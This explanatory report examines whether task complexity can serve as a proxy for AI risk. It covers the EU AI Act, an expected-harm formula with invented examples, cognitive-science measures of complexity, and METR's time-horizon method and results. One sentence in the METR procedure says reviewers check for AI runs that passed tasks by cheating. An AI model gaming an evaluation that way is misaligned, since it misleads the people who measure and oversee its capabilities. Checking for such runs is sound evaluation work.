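# Task complexity as a proxy for the risk of an AI system

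## What risk, task complexity and a proxy are

The complexity of a task is how many elements and steps it has and how much the steps depend on one another. People who write laws about AI systems, test them or build them often treat task complexity as a sign of how dangerous a system is. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts heavier duties on riskier systems, lists high-risk uses, but its Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does no more than, for example, a narrow procedural task. Evaluators grow more worried as AI systems finish tasks that take skilled people hours or days (the length of task a system can manage is its "time horizon"). In both cases, task complexity, or something close to it, serves as a proxy for risk, which means that people use it because it is easy to observe and risk is hard to observe.

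### Risk

The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Engineers have long used nearly the same definition. It appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 also breaks the probability into three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

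The two texts differ over what counts as harm. Guide 51 covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Article 3 does not define harm, but its list of "serious incidents" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully screens out women therefore falls within the Act's concerns, even though it causes no injury or physical damage. Considering only physical harm would understate the risk of such a tool, which can be a simple sorting program.

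"Combined" does not specify a method. The usual one is to multiply the likelihood of an event by the measurable harm it would cause, which the legal scholar Margot Kaminski describes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) as the mathematician's version of risk.

### Complexity, difficulty, length and autonomy

Writers on AI often run four properties together.

- Complexity belongs to the task alone. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by the school method takes the same steps whoever does it.
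- Difficulty depends on the performer too. It is how likely a given person or machine is to fail. A person with a pencil will often slip in that multiplication, and a calculator won't.
- Length, or human completion time, is how long a skilled person needs. Copying out a thousand addresses fills a working day without being complex or difficult. Judging whether a signature is a good forgery takes seconds and is easy to get wrong.
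- Autonomy is a property of the system: how far its developers have designed it to run without its user's involvement.

Autonomy is the one people most readily infer from the task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. Their example is an agent (an AI system that takes actions) whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. This agent has high autonomy even though its task is trivial. A much more capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask its user before every action, however hard its work.

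Examples of these mix-ups are easy to find in published work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy and goal complexity as separate dimensions, then suggests approximating complexity by the length of the plan a task needs, compared with human effort. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviews earlier work that graded autonomy by whether a task takes humans minutes, hours, days or months. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which record how often a system succeeds. These choices are understandable, because length and success rates are much easier to measure than complexity or autonomy. But someone who infers risk from task length is making several substitutions, any of which can fail independently of the others.

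Everyday examples make task complexity look like a more reliable sign of risk than it is. To illustrate what a complex goal is, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast turning off a light switch with choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. Choosing the interest rate is more complex and also has far greater consequences. But turning off the switch on a patient's ventilator is as simple as turning off a light switch, and it could kill the patient.

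### From task to harm

A rough formula helps to keep the pieces apart. Over a year, say:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × share of those that change an outcome × severity

The third factor is a share of all errors, and the fourth is a share of the errors that got through. The formula follows Guide 51 fairly closely. Uses stand for exposure, errors for hazardous events, and the two shares for the chances of avoiding harm. Reliability engineers do something similar when they rank the ways a machine can fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a "risk priority number" that draws on severity, likelihood of occurrence and ease of detection.

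Complexity could affect two of the five factors. A task with more steps has more places to go wrong, which would raise the error rate. Errors in a complicated output may also be harder to catch, although people might check complicated work more carefully than simple work. The definition of complexity doesn't determine the other three factors. The number of uses depends on who adopts the system, whether an uncaught error changes an outcome depends on what people do with the output, and severity depends on what they are deciding.

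Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. The second is more dangerous, although choosing a trade is equally complex for both. The number of uses can also affect risk on its own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the repository of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, because some risks, such as those from bias, become relevant when use is widespread.

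In a hypothetical example, one of two AI systems checks whether benefit claims carry a signature. If it wrongly marks a form as unsigned, the claim may stall and cost the claimant money. The other system drafts the tax analysis for company mergers, and specialists review its drafts.

| | Signature checker | Merger tax analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 0.2% | 20% |
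| Share of errors not caught | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that change an outcome | 20% | 50% |
| Changed outcomes per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average severity | €300 | €10,000 |
| Expected harm per year | €300,000 | €100,000 |

The tax system errs a hundred times as often as the signature checker, and each of its harmful errors costs over thirty times as much. Yet the signature checker does three times as much harm in total. The harm per use is about €100 for a tax analysis and six cents for a signature check. Which system is riskier therefore depends on whether one judges a single use or the whole system, and laws like the AI Act classify systems.

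This example is invented, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible. If a tax error cost €30,000 on average, the two systems would cause equal harm, and above that the system with the harder task would cause more. Comparing two uses of the signature checker may be more telling. If the same program checked raffle entries, where a wrong rejection costs someone ten cents, the task would be just as complex, but with the other factors unchanged the yearly harm would fall from €300,000 to €100.

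### What the product leaves out

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how errors cluster. An average of a thousand wrongly stalled claims a year could mean a steady number each week, or it could mean nine years with none and one year with ten thousand, after a software update leaves the program unable to read blue ink. The second pattern is much worse for an office that can correct only a few dozen cases a week. Errors from a single widely used program are quite likely to follow this pattern, because every copy has the same flaw.

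Measuring the factors separately can also lead to underestimating risk. If the errors that reviewers miss tend to be the more severe ones, multiplying by the average severity of all errors gives too low a figure. Adversaries make this problem worse. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who learns from the first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

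Expected harm is also a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a €100 billion loss adds €100,000 to expected harm, the same as the invented tax system, but few people would regard the two as equally acceptable. Nor could anyone estimate that one-in-a-million chance from a log of ordinary errors. Other industries deal with this by directly limiting the probability of the worst events. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

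The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Kaminski warns that adding up harm this way can mean dismissing immense harm to individuals when the collective benefit is large, and that easily quantified harms tend to crowd out the rest. The formula also counts only harm that results from a system's errors, so a system that correctly does what a fraudster asks has an error rate of zero and a calculated risk of zero. Misuse of very capable systems requires a different calculation, in which success at the task is the source of the danger.

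### Why regulators want proxies

A proxy is useful because risk itself usually can't be measured, at least not in time to act on it. Several of the factors above are unknown until a system is in use, and for new kinds of AI there is little record of past harm from which to estimate them. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle but consider current estimates too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do.

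Under the law, someone has to sort AI systems by risk before any harm happens. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Risk levels*, summarizes the AI Act's approach as stricter rules for higher risk, with few or none for the large majority of applications, such as spam filters. The legal texts give limited help with this sorting. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework specifies an acceptable level of risk or a mathematical way to verify compliance.

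Proxies also save effort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares AI thresholds with a US labour law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. It adds that developers can prepare better if they know early which rules will apply to them. The use of proxies is older than AI. The *Risk Lexicon* from the OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, notes that some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance in place of the likelihood of a hazard.

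### Five tests of a usable proxy

The most studied proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of training compute by listing six features that make it useful to regulators, including that it tracks risk, is easy to measure early and is hard to circumvent. Partly regrouping their list and adding the consequences of mistakes gives five tests for any proxy, including task complexity.

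1. It rises with risk. Among the systems a regulator has to sort, those that score higher should usually be more dangerous. The link can also fade. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's compute threshold within months, a line that dates from 2023.

2. Someone can measure it before deployment. Developers can estimate compute before training even begins. The number of users is probably closer to actual harm, but it arrives only after release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between how well a quantity predicts risk and how much it costs to measure.

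3. Different assessors agree on it. Two people who examine the same system should reach the same answer, and at least one of them should be independent of the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a lesson here from an earlier AI rule in New York: where companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may simply conclude that it doesn't. Under the Commission's *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" is whatever use the provider specifies in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. The first description of the task thus comes from the party with most to gain from a simple one.

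4. Its two kinds of error cost little. A proxy can pass a dangerous system, which is wrongful exemption, or flag a harmless one, which is needless alarm. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, illustrate both with compute: a threshold may miss misinformation bots that need little of it and catch climate models that need a lot. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a better proxy or a second one alongside. The costs are rarely equal. When a flag merely leads to a closer look, that look can correct a needless alarm, whereas a wrongly exempted system may get no second look until it has hurt someone.

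5. It is hard to game. A correlation in past data comes from people who had no reason to manipulate the measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the problem formally: a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not imply that the policy with the best proxy score is also best for the target. Wang and colleagues give a case from farming. EU law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, with risks that may be as large or larger. For task complexity the equivalent move is cheap. A provider can cut one complicated job into ten steps and describe each of them, truthfully, as simple.

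## How cognitive science measures task complexity

Psychologists and management researchers measured task complexity long before anyone used it to judge AI systems, because they wanted to know why people perform worse on some tasks than on others. Most of their measures are counts, but researchers have never agreed on what to count.

### Cues, acts and changes

Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, describes any task through its products, acts and information cues. A product is what the task yields, such as a decision or a finished form. An act is an activity the task requires, and a cue is a piece of information the person uses along the way. From these he derives three dimensions. In their basic form, the formulas are:

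- Component complexity = Σ Wᵢ, where Wᵢ is the number of distinct cues that act i requires.
- Coordinative complexity = Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ is the number of precedence relations for act i, meaning other acts that have to come before it.
- Dynamic complexity = the sum of the changes in the first two from one period to the next.

Overall complexity is then a weighted sum, α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic.

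*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) scores the task of predicting, with help from an AI model, whether a defendant will reoffend. The person doing the task sees eight cues, made up of seven facts about the defendant and the model's prediction. The task has three steps: making a first guess, looking at the prediction and giving a final answer. Nothing changes during the task, so it scores (8, 3, 0). This method simplifies Wood's second dimension by counting steps instead of precedence relations. It keeps the three numbers separate because it isn't evident how the dimensions relate to one another, and nobody can choose weights without knowing how they do.

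Campbell (1988) focused more on how clearly a task leads to its result. He named four sources of complexity: several possible paths to the goal, several desired outcomes, conflict among those outcomes, and uncertain links between actions and results. Counting cues would miss most of these. A caterer planning a wedding menu faces all four. Many menus might work, the food has to be both cheap and impressive, those two aims conflict, and nobody knows how many guests will choose the fish.

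In a 2012 review, Liu and Li listed 24 definitions of task complexity and organised the field into ten dimensions: size, variety, ambiguity, relationship, variability, unreliability, novelty, incongruity, action complexity and temporal demand. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, tabulate the 24 definitions and class 20 as objective, meaning that they depend only on the task. The list includes time pressure and physical demand, but not how bad the result is if the person gets the task wrong. The closest entry is the number of outcomes.

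### How much a person must relate at once

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposes measuring a task's complexity by the number of variables a person has to relate to one another at the same moment. The number of steps is a poor guide to mental load, and the paper gives the example of counting the peas in a box, which takes many steps but very little thought. The complexity of a whole task is that of its most demanding step, assuming people use the easiest strategy available to them.

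Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money one has, the relation is binary, between money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how freely one spends, the relation has three variables and is ternary. If hunger also affects spending, but only for people who aren't really poor, it is quaternary.

Extra variables add to the complexity only if they interact. Halford and colleagues test for this by checking whether a relation can be split into simpler ones without losing information. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but the relation is really binary because the game alone determines the place. Two lists, one of who plays what and one of where each game happens, can be joined to recover exactly the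 original three facts. If Mark also played soccer at the school, joining the lists would produce a false fact, that John played soccer at the school, so the relation would be ternary.

People seem to manage about four variables at once, and their performance gradually worsens beyond that. Part of the evidence comes from studies of memory and visual scanning. Halford and colleagues also asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to reading statistics, for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Fourteen said three-way, which relates four variables (three factors and an outcome), ten said two-way, and six said four-way. Such self-reports are weak evidence alone, and Halford and colleagues rely more on the rough agreement between methods. *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects* used a memory task with pairs of Japanese characters. Areas associated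 with working memory were more active when participants had to deal with relations between the characters, even though that condition had fewer distinct elements. The study did not explain activity in one other area.

The limit also explains why a short sentence can be hard to understand. In "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", an example from Halford and colleagues, the reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time.

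People can get around the limit in two ways, segmentation and chunking. Segmentation means breaking the task into steps small enough to do one after another, as in adding long numbers column by column. Chunking means treating several related things as one, as when a driver reads speed off a dial as a single number, without thinking about distance and time. But a person can't use the relations inside a chunk without unpacking it. The driver can't work out from the dial alone how speed would change if the same trip took half the time.

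Cognitive load theory, which is mainly a theory of teaching, has a similar measure called element interactivity. It is the number of elements a learner has to process together to understand something. Chen and colleagues count 28 elements for a novice learning to solve a/b = c for a, but only one for an expert who already knows the whole solution.

The measure separates complexity from difficulty. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult because there are so many, but it isn't complex, since each symbol can be learned on its own. Layout also affects the count. By this measure, one geometry problem has about eight elements when the explanation is printed beside the diagram and perhaps two when it is printed on the diagram, because the reader no longer has to search for each angle.

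Counting interacting elements takes a lot of judgement. Chen and colleagues give memorising the area of a parallelogram (base times height) a count of four. They give memorising the much longer formula for sin(A + B) a count of one, on the grounds that its parts don't interact. It is hard to see why only the first formula's parts would interact. They acknowledge that the counts are estimates, and say that most experiments therefore compare only tasks whose counts differ greatly. A regulator deciding whether a task is narrow enough to exempt would often have to judge much smaller differences.

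### A worked example: job applications

One clerk might copy ten fields from each of 100 job applications, all on the same printed form, into a spreadsheet. A second clerk might be given a list of the 100 applicants and their scores, and sort it by score. Software routinely does both jobs, but cognitive science's measures of task complexity were designed for people.

Component complexity is the number of distinct cues in a task. The copying clerk uses ten field labels, which are the same on every form, and 1,000 entries, for a total of 1,010 cues. The ordering clerk uses 100 scores.

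Copying has no precedence relations, because the clerk can copy the fields in any order. The ordering clerk inserts applicants one at a time into a growing list. Each insertion after the first must follow the one before it, which gives 99 precedence relations if only the immediately preceding act counts. The material doesn't change during either job, so dynamic complexity is zero for both.

In terms of relational complexity, copying is binary because it relates a label to an entry. Comparing two scores is also binary, and the length of the list doesn't matter because the clerk makes one comparison at a time. The method relies on a harder idea: if Ana outscores Ben and Ben outscores Carla, then Ana outscores Carla, so the clerk doesn't need to compare Ana and Carla. Halford and colleagues show that this inference is ternary and can't be reduced to binary relations. A clerk who has been taught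 the procedure can follow it without making this inference, but a clerk who has to invent the procedure probably needs to make it.

A third clerk gets no scores and has to produce them before ordering the applicants. Experience is worth more with some degrees than with others, and how much more depends on the vacancy. The clerk therefore has to relate experience, degree, vacancy and score, which is a quaternary relation. The cues are 100 records of experience, 100 degrees, one vacancy and the 100 new scores, or 301 in all. The clerk has to score each applicant before inserting them into the order, which adds 100 precedence relations to the earlier 99.

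| | Copy ten fields from 100 forms | Order 100 applicants by a given score | Score and order 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component complexity | 1,010 | 100 | 301 |
| Coordinative complexity | 0 | 99 | 199 |
| Dynamic complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relational complexity | 2 | 2 (3 to invent the method) | 4 |

Scoring applicants is more complex than ordering them by a given score on every measure except dynamic complexity, which is zero for all three jobs. Copying is the most complex of the three by component complexity and the least by coordinative complexity, and it ties with ordering by relational complexity. In Wood's weighted sum, ordering is more complex than copying only if one precedence relation weighs more than nine cues. Relational complexity comes closest to what most people would probably expect, with copying and ordering as easy clerical jobs and scoring near the limit of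 what a person can think through at once.

The totals also depend on how one counts. Under a strict reading of "distinct" acts, copying 100 email addresses is one act repeated, so it counts once regardless of the size of the pile. The clerk's method can also change the total. A clerk who repeatedly scans the pile for the highest remaining score makes 4,950 comparisons. One who inserts each applicant into a sorted list by checking the middle, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, needs at most 573. If each comparison counted as an act, the same task would be much more complex for the first clerk than for the second.

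None of these figures would have to change if the forms were raffle entries instead of job applications.

### Does complexity belong to the task or the person?

Wood and Campbell define complexity without reference to who performs the task. Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw, since the same material can be very complex for one person and simple for another. They think complexity depends on both the material and what the person already knows. They concede that other researchers who take the person into account haven't reached agreement either. Only two of the 24 definitions in Liu and Li's list mention prior knowledge.

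A good reason to leave the person out of the definition of complexity is that the term then describes the task itself. If complexity depends on knowledge, a clerk's copying job becomes less complex as the clerk learns it, and complexity starts to resemble task difficulty. Element interactivity falls between a measure of the task alone and a measure of difficulty. It counts elements, as Wood's measure does, but the count depends on who is doing the task. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) takes a similar middle position. It defines complexity by the number of cues a person has to process, within a framework that covers the person, the task and the situation.

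The task-only view is more convenient for a regulator because two assessors can count cues and steps from the same document, but the count is only as accurate as the document. *Towards a Dynamic Theory of Enacted Complexity* criticises both Wood's and Campbell's indicators for relying on an idealised description of the task, separate from how people carry it out. The study instead followed a video game project for 15 months and analysed records of 2,428 tasks. Under the AI Act, a provider has to classify a system before it is in use, when this kind of evidence doesn't yet exist.

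The person-based view has a different problem when a machine performs the task. Chen and colleagues can estimate what counts as one element for a student by testing the student's knowledge or asking the teacher. They offer no equivalent method for software, and it isn't obvious what one would be.

### Complexity in studies of people working with AI

Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 127 papers, published between January 2019 and August 2022, that reported experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Few of the experiments were designed to account for task complexity, and the survey cites only three that were. Two of these varied the number of features that participants saw. In one, the human-AI team performed worse as the number grew. In the other, participants who saw more features had more trouble spotting the model's errors. The third compared two levels of complexity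 and found no effect on performance, which Salimzadeh and colleagues attribute to participants learning during the experiment.

The result about spotting errors is directly relevant to risk because it concerns the share of errors that people miss. It is some evidence that complexity can make AI errors harder to notice, at least when complexity means more information on the screen.

The Delft team then scored the tasks using its own version of Wood's counts and found that the same kind of task could score very differently. The scores reflect the design of an experiment more than the decision it simulates. In the team's examples, tasks about predicting reoffending range from 8 to 132 cues and from 10 to 200 steps. The study with 132 cues combined reoffending with loan default and displayed many variables in scatter plots. The number of steps depends heavily on how many cases the experimenters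 gave each participant, which often depends on the budget. Explanations of the AI's advice also add cues, so a feature meant to help the user raises the score.

Even the labels "low", "medium" and "high" are questionable. The survey classes five to nine cues as medium, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, but Halford and colleagues had already argued for lowering that estimate to about four.

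The survey does contain some support for using complexity as a proxy for risk. More than 93% of the low-complexity tasks were low-stakes and needed no expertise, while the most complex tasks tended to be high-stakes. If that pattern held outside the laboratory, exempting simple tasks would usually be safe. There are several reasons to doubt that it does:

- About two thirds of the studies didn't state what was at stake, so the Delft team had to judge for themselves.
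- Researchers often simplify tasks so that online workers with no training can do them, and most of the simple yes-or-no decisions in the survey were artificial. An exercise invented for an experiment has low stakes whatever its complexity.
- The exceptions include the kind of case that regulators care about. Approving job applications, which the survey classes as high-stakes, has only five cues. One restaurant-or-hotel style task, recommending places to visit, is low-stakes and has 51.

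Salimzadeh and colleagues don't claim that their scores measure risk. They say that there is no way to translate stakes into cues or acts, and list this as a limitation of the framework.

Labour economists have a simpler tool. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, wanted to compare experiments on how much AI helps workers, so they needed to sort the tasks in those experiments. Their rubric amounts to four questions:

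1. How much knowledge does the task require?
2. How clear is the goal?
3. How much do the parts of the task depend on one another?
4. How much context does the worker need?

A task that scores high on at least three of the four dimensions counts as complex. By this standard, over 70% of the experimental studies reviewed used simple tasks, on which AI tended to help novices most. The evidence on who benefits more on complex tasks was mixed.

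The rubric is easier to use than Wood's formulas, and its question about goals covers some of the ambiguity that Campbell cared about. But a task must score high on three of the four questions to count as complex, so, oddly, one that needs deep expertise and a lot of context still counts as simple if its goal is clear and its parts are independent. The rubric also doesn't measure stakes. Copying a patient's drug allergy from a letter into a hospital record would count as simple because it takes little knowledge or context and has a clear goal, even though an error could harm the patient.

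### What the measures can predict

Halford and colleagues test their measure against mental load in reasoning and in understanding sentences, and against the age at which children master particular concepts. The main support for element interactivity comes from teaching experiments. Chen and colleagues describe four from 1994 in which changing the layout of learning materials made a large difference when element interactivity was high and none when it was low. Wood relates his dimensions to how well people perform a task. All three measures concern human performance and the mental effort behind it.

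Researchers kept the focus on people when they applied the measures to software. Tran-Cao, Lévesque and Meunier used Wood's model to measure the complexity of a program while it is still at the planning stage. They dropped the dynamic dimension because it was too hard to capture that early, and they still used "complexity" to mean the human effort that the software demands. They note that over 100 measures of software complexity existed by then, with no consensus about what it is. One of these measures, the cyclomatic number, counts the independent paths through a program's code and has a more direct link to error, since it is related to the number of defects. But it describes the code, and a program's length may not reflect how complex people find the task it performs.

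This research gives little reason to expect the measures to predict AI errors. Halford and colleagues warn that the best strategy for a person may not match any algorithm an AI system would use. They also exclude vision from their theory, because seeing places no measurable load on the kind of thinking they study. Recognising a friend's face is effortless for most people, yet computers were bad at it for decades. Human error rates vary with the type of task, but separate evidence is needed to show whether AI error rates vary in the same way, and how well human completion time, the measure that AI evaluators prefer, predicts AI errors.

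The measures may be more useful when applied to the people around an AI system than to the system itself. Someone who reviews its output has the same limited working memory as Halford's participants. If checking one recommendation means relating five or six variables at once, the reviewer will probably miss errors, even if the recommendation was easy for the system to produce.

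## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a human

The best-known measure of the difficulty of tasks an AI system can complete comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR grades each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then gives each AI model a time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

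METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. It uses time because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. If that is right, AI models should fail more often at tasks that take people longer, and in the original data they did.

### The procedure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which comes down to six steps.

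1. METR assembles a suite of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 of them, in about 80 families of similar tasks. Five are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, 157 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and 66 are very short software tasks from SWAA. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can.
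3. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes, because one slow worker pulls it up more. Failed attempts don't count. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
4. The AI model attempts every task several times. METR connects it to software tools, starts six independent runs per task, and scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also check for runs that passed by cheating.
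5. METR fits a curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom and the chance of success up the side.
6. It reads the horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

METR doesn't count a job as long if it can be split into short, independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This rule makes human completion time a better proxy for complexity. A long task in the suite usually has many steps that depend on earlier steps, which is roughly what Wood's coordinative complexity measures.

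### The formula

In a technical note, METR writes the curve as:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at the task.
- t is the task's human completion time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
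- log is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

METR knows t for each task and the share of runs that passed. For each model separately, it finds the values of h and β that make those results most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate, which means sixteen near-identical tasks count as four.

If a task's human time equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Solving that for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

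t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β). The slope therefore matters a great deal. Here are two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Human time for the task | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

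The first model's 80% horizon is two hours, and the second model's is only 30 minutes. Anyone who needed reliable work would much prefer the first, even though both models have the same headline figure.

METR publishes no horizons for 99% success. One of the method's main developers, in a discussion of its limits for METR, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The invented signature checker from the start of this report makes an error in 0.2% of uses. METR's measurements couldn't distinguish it from a system with an error rate several times as high.

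The horizon is based on how long tasks take a human, but people tend to misread it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

### Where the measurements stand

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

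Growth used to be slower. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. METR's earlier estimates, some with very wide 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
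| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which described the 228-task suite in January. They predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

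The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model passed most of the longest tasks in the suite, which left little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November suite is partly a response to this problem.

Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were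 "clearly below the bar".

The way developers train models is probably part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. That suits coding and mathematics much better than choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Because there are few judgment tasks, there is little evidence of how fast models will improve at them. But the results suggest that two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, depending on whether a computer can check the result.

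### How accurate the human times are

METR estimates in its note on the formula that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two. Estimates are also most common for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates.

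Errors in estimating task length probably make METR's figures for the longest tasks too high, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. In March, METR calculated that correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Failed attempts introduce an error in the opposite direction. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six hours, but METR ignores the attempt in its calculation because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons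 would shift by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, so the doubling time doesn't change. An error affects the growth rate only if it is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't released.

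The choice of tasks can affect a model's estimated time horizon as much as how the tasks are timed. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In a later check, leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from removing a few RE-Bench problems on which the model had done unusually well.

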